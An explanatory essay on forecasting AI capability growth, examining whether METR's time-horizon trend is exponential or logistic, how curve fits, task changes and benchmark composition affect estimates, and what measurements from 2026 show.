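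Combining results from many models reduces random errors, but not the errors that come from giving them all the same tests. When METR changed its tasks that January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks therefore moved this estimate about twice as much as a logistic slowdown would at a tenth of the ceiling.

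More early data wouldn't solve the problem either. The matching exponential equals *K*e<sup>−*kt*<sub>0</sub></sup> × e<sup>*kt*</sup>, so early data determine the growth rate *k* and the combination *K*e<sup>−*kt*<sub>0</sub></sup>, but not *K* and *t*<sub>0</sub> separately. A ceiling twice as high, with the inflection point one doubling time later, produces the same early curve.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) uses simulated data to show how hard it is to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from early points. The true curve has a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, and each data set has 16 points with random noise. Standard software couldn't find a best fit when the points came only from times −5 to −2, where the curve is below 12 per cent of its ceiling, or when they extended to the inflection point. With points up to time 2, where the curve has reached 88 per cent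 of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the points extended to time 3, where the curve has reached 95 per cent.

The noise in this simulation is as large for low values as for high ones, so it swamps the earliest points. But a reader who repeated the exercise with 10,000 early points and a more forgiving method recovered the growth rate to within about 10 per cent, although the ceiling and inflection point were still very uncertain.

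People who fit S-curves professionally disagree about how much of the curve the data must cover. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling should be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), by a former modeller of drug effects, recommends data that reach at least 95 per cent of the maximum. METR's horizons are not accurate to within 10 per cent and, as far as anyone knows, have not reached 95 per cent of their maximum.

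The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs make the curve level off as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. Modis, who estimates having fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to historical data, compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

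### METR's straight line and a rival S-curve

METR's trend comes from a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons,

log *h* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*d*

where *h* is a model's horizon and *d* its release date. A straight line in log *h* is an exponential in *h*, and in its original study METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in log *h*. That sounds decisive, but a straight line can also fit a curve well. Fitted to the parabola *y* = *x*<sup>2</sup> between 0 and 1, a straight line accounts for 94 per cent of the variation.

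The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons were less stable: counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such a shift doesn't change the number of doublings between models, so the trend can be right even if the individual horizons are wrong. The slope could still be biased if METR hired more capable people for the harder tasks. Their times would make those tasks look too short, and the true trend would be steeper.

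In a February 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons, in plain minutes, of the 15 models that had led METR's ranking. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

Much of the conflict with METR's straight line comes from whether the fit measures errors in minutes or in logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes, and 147 minutes for one with a horizon of 137. In minutes, the squared errors are 16 and 100, so the second error matters more. In doublings, they are 1 and about 0.01, so the first matters a hundred times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, while METR's logarithmic fit depends on the whole history.

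Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But they calculated both errors in minutes, which favours the sigmoid because they had fitted it to minutes. The sigmoid has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, and neither curve was tested on models left out of its fit. They acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

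A single logistic curve also fits the early history poorly, because its doubling time can only lengthen, whereas the doubling time METR measured got shorter. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but 165 days (about five and a half months) for the period since 2023.

Ge and colleagues have an explanation for the faster growth. They divide a model's capability into two parts, the abilities of the basic language model and its ability to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced the first model trained specifically for such reasoning, o1-preview, in September 2024. In simplified form, their second model is

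horizon = base × (1 + reasoning)

where both parts follow sigmoids, and reasoning counts only for AI models trained to do it. As the base levels off, reasoning takes over, and the product can keep growing almost exponentially. Their fit puts the inflection point of the base at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Unless developers found another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, progress would then level off.

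They tested this structure with sigmoids, exponentials and flexible curves called splines, and the mean squared errors were 203.69, 2,874.67 and 511.80 respectively. These errors in minutes are a poor guide to which model is right, even though fitting all three in the same way makes the comparison look fairer. The exponential version includes METR's curve as a special case, with the contribution of reasoning set to zero, so its best fit in minutes couldn't have a larger error than METR's 339.93. Its much larger error shows that the models were instead fitted to the pattern of successes and failures on individual tasks.

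### How the S-curve's forecast turned out

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their first curve, but one can estimate it, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's original tests gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 a horizon of 110. The two models appeared in April and July 2025, on either side of the inflection point in June. The curve should therefore be at roughly 100 minutes at that point, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

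METR currently estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has a horizon of 719 minutes. It later put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, almost five times the estimated ceiling.

Part of this difference comes from METR's new tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the old tasks and 214 on the new ones, so the ceiling on the new scale would be about 310 minutes, or 250 if METR's March correction lowered the estimates by a fifth. Opus 4.6 by itself doesn't clearly exceed the 310-minute ceiling, because its interval starts at 300 minutes. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times that ceiling.

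The result shows that horizons weren't levelling off at a few hours. METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 7.7 hours at the end of March 2026. Even METR's faster estimate, a doubling every 131 days, gives only 12.4 hours. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, because the data don't show whether growth is logistic or exponential.

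The two-part model is harder to refute. Its forecast was similar to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off only after that. By then the leading models' time horizons had passed 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, so the original chart couldn't show whether the forecast was right.

Evidence about the base is easier to find. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on short tasks without letting it write out its reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It estimated a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that such horizons might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If base capability means what a model can do without written reasoning, it has not levelled off since November 2024. The two parts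 may not be independent, though, because training a model to reason step by step could also improve its immediate answers.

A later version of the paper, *Position*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and doesn't mention Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, but it adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. From the start, Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible. The miss shows that their alternative was fragile, but it doesn't undermine their warning that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile too.

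### Estimating a trend's future from its age

Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a list of failed S-curve forecasts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that anyone who expects AI progress to level off soon should explain what will stop it. He thinks anyone who can't should use Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far.

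He gives the example of a geyser with a sign that shows the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive just before the end of a very long interval. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely.

To turn this into a probability, let *f* be the fraction of the trend's life that has already passed. If we observe the trend at a random moment, *f* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trend of age *T* lasts for *T*/*f* in total, so it ends within the next *s* years if *f* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *s*). The chance of this is

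1 − *T*/(*T* + *s*)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50 per cent. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. Under this formula the average is infinite, because some trends last extremely long.)

The result depends on when the trend began. Alexander's own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024.

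| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, when Alexander says rapid progress began | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, when METR's data begin | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% |

The rule estimates when the trend will end, but the trend could end by accelerating again rather than levelling off. Whether a trend changes shape also depends on the scale, since a straight line on a plot of log *h* curves upwards when *h* is plotted in minutes.

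Another weakness is the assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment. People start to argue about a trend when it becomes impressive, which may be more likely at some stages than at others. We also know more about AI than a visitor knows about the geyser. Nobody expects a healthy 90-year-old to live another 90 years, because we know roughly how long people live. For AI, we know something about the spending behind the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in training AI has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a company that now spends $1 billion on training a model would have to spend about $610 billion in seven years. The trend could continue without such spending only if better algorithms or hardware made up the difference.

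Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust detailed models. He reports that forecasters who model the inputs think scaling can continue at its current pace for another few years. Modeling the inputs is a better basis for a forecast than the trend's age, though it depends on how well the forecasters understand those inputs.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

METR's fit and its rival share a weakness, since both describe data that was used to fit the curves. Epoch AI published a stricter comparison in April 2026. Epoch fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the error. It then added one more model and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

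Epoch used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. Three consist of straight lines: a single line, a line that may have one break, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five speed up smoothly and include an exponential and a hyperbola. Because Epoch took the logarithm of the horizons, an exponential on that measure means the horizons' doubling time keeps shrinking.

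Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch compared eight curves, none of which has a ceiling, so it couldn't have selected a logistic curve. It could still have detected a slowdown, because a line with a break can flatten after the break. Instead, three of the four measures showed progress speeding up until early 2026, and the fourth showed a steady pace.

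Epoch offers two possible reasons why WeirdML differs. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch adds that the three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

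### Whether changes in the tests caused the acceleration of 2024

The measured pace of progress may also have changed because the tests changed. Around the time reasoning models appeared, test-makers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new models were best at these skills, so adding such tests raised their scores on an index of general capability.

Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. If the ECI doesn't fully correct for this, constant progress will look faster on the newer benchmarks.

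METR's horizons may have a similar problem, because METR combined different kinds of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single small actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. The same improvement on each step raises the odds of success more on a long task than on a short one. Suppose that an AI's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent. On a one-step task, its odds of success roughly double, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. On a 20-step task where every step must succeed, its success rate rises from 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12 per cent, to 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent, and its odds roughly quadruple.

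The share of METR's tasks that the best models completed began to rise faster once it passed about 25 per cent, which is roughly where the small actions end. A strange result also suggests that a single curve doesn't fit both kinds of task well. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR's formula uses one slope for both kinds of task. Perfect scores on the short tasks make that slope steeper, so the curve reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

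WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout, was the only one of Epoch's measures that showed no acceleration. This is consistent with changes in the tests having caused the acceleration in the other measures. If so, the ECI and the horizons are not independent evidence of acceleration, since both moved from easier, less discriminating tests to harder, more discriminating ones at about the same time.

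The change of tests is a plausible explanation, but it can't account for everything, because reasoning models also did better than other models on the same tests. It could still have exaggerated the increase in the yearly pace. The steady pace on WeirdML doesn't resolve the question, because Epoch's explanations for it are plausible too. A better check would be to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks that cover the whole period from before 2024 to the present, if enough of them are still hard for the best models. Even if the change of tests caused all of the acceleration in 2024, the corrected trend would be steady progress, not a slowdown.

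*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found a different irregularity in METR's scale. It used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how AI difficulty varies with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

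Between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes, March 2023) and o3 (92 minutes, April 2025), the best models crossed a range of time horizons where each doubling required a smaller gain in ability, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably came from the time-horizon scale. Horizons then rose from 92 minutes to at least 16 hours in about a year, even though each doubling again required a larger gain in ability. Progress since 2025 is therefore more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

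### Measurements from autumn 2026

The ECI has continued to rise at a steady or slightly faster pace. A Russian news report from November, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may include different models, so the gap between them is weak evidence of acceleration. Neither suggests that progress is levelling off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much clearer increase for Anthropic's models alone, to about twice the earlier pace.

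On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues presented a new set of METR tasks that extends the horizon chart beyond its old limit. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check. This counts against the two-part model's forecast of a levelling-off after July 2026.

METR has graded AI models on tasks that require judgement, but it has no growth curve for these tasks. The best models' attempts to design new tests for AI went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The grades are ordinal, so they show that the models improved but not how fast. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

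Data from everyday work at AI companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He points to the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that the company's models complete 80 per cent of the time. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

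But OpenAI's figures look quite different at a success rate of 50 per cent. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's models completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March, and 46 per cent by autumn. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a rough estimate of the horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in autumn | Increase |
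|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

If the later data come from October, the horizon at 50 per cent doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The horizon at 80 per cent barely grew. Estimating it requires extrapolating to tasks much shorter than two hours, but the result is close to the 15 minutes that Naam calculated from OpenAI's earlier data.

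The difference arises because success came to depend less on how long a task was. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's models succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring the training of other models, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. An AI that is bad at some kinds of work will fail even short tasks of those kinds, which keeps its 80 per cent horizon low even if it does well on long tasks of other kinds. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to AI as the models improved. If they now give it harder ones, both horizons have grown more than these figures show.
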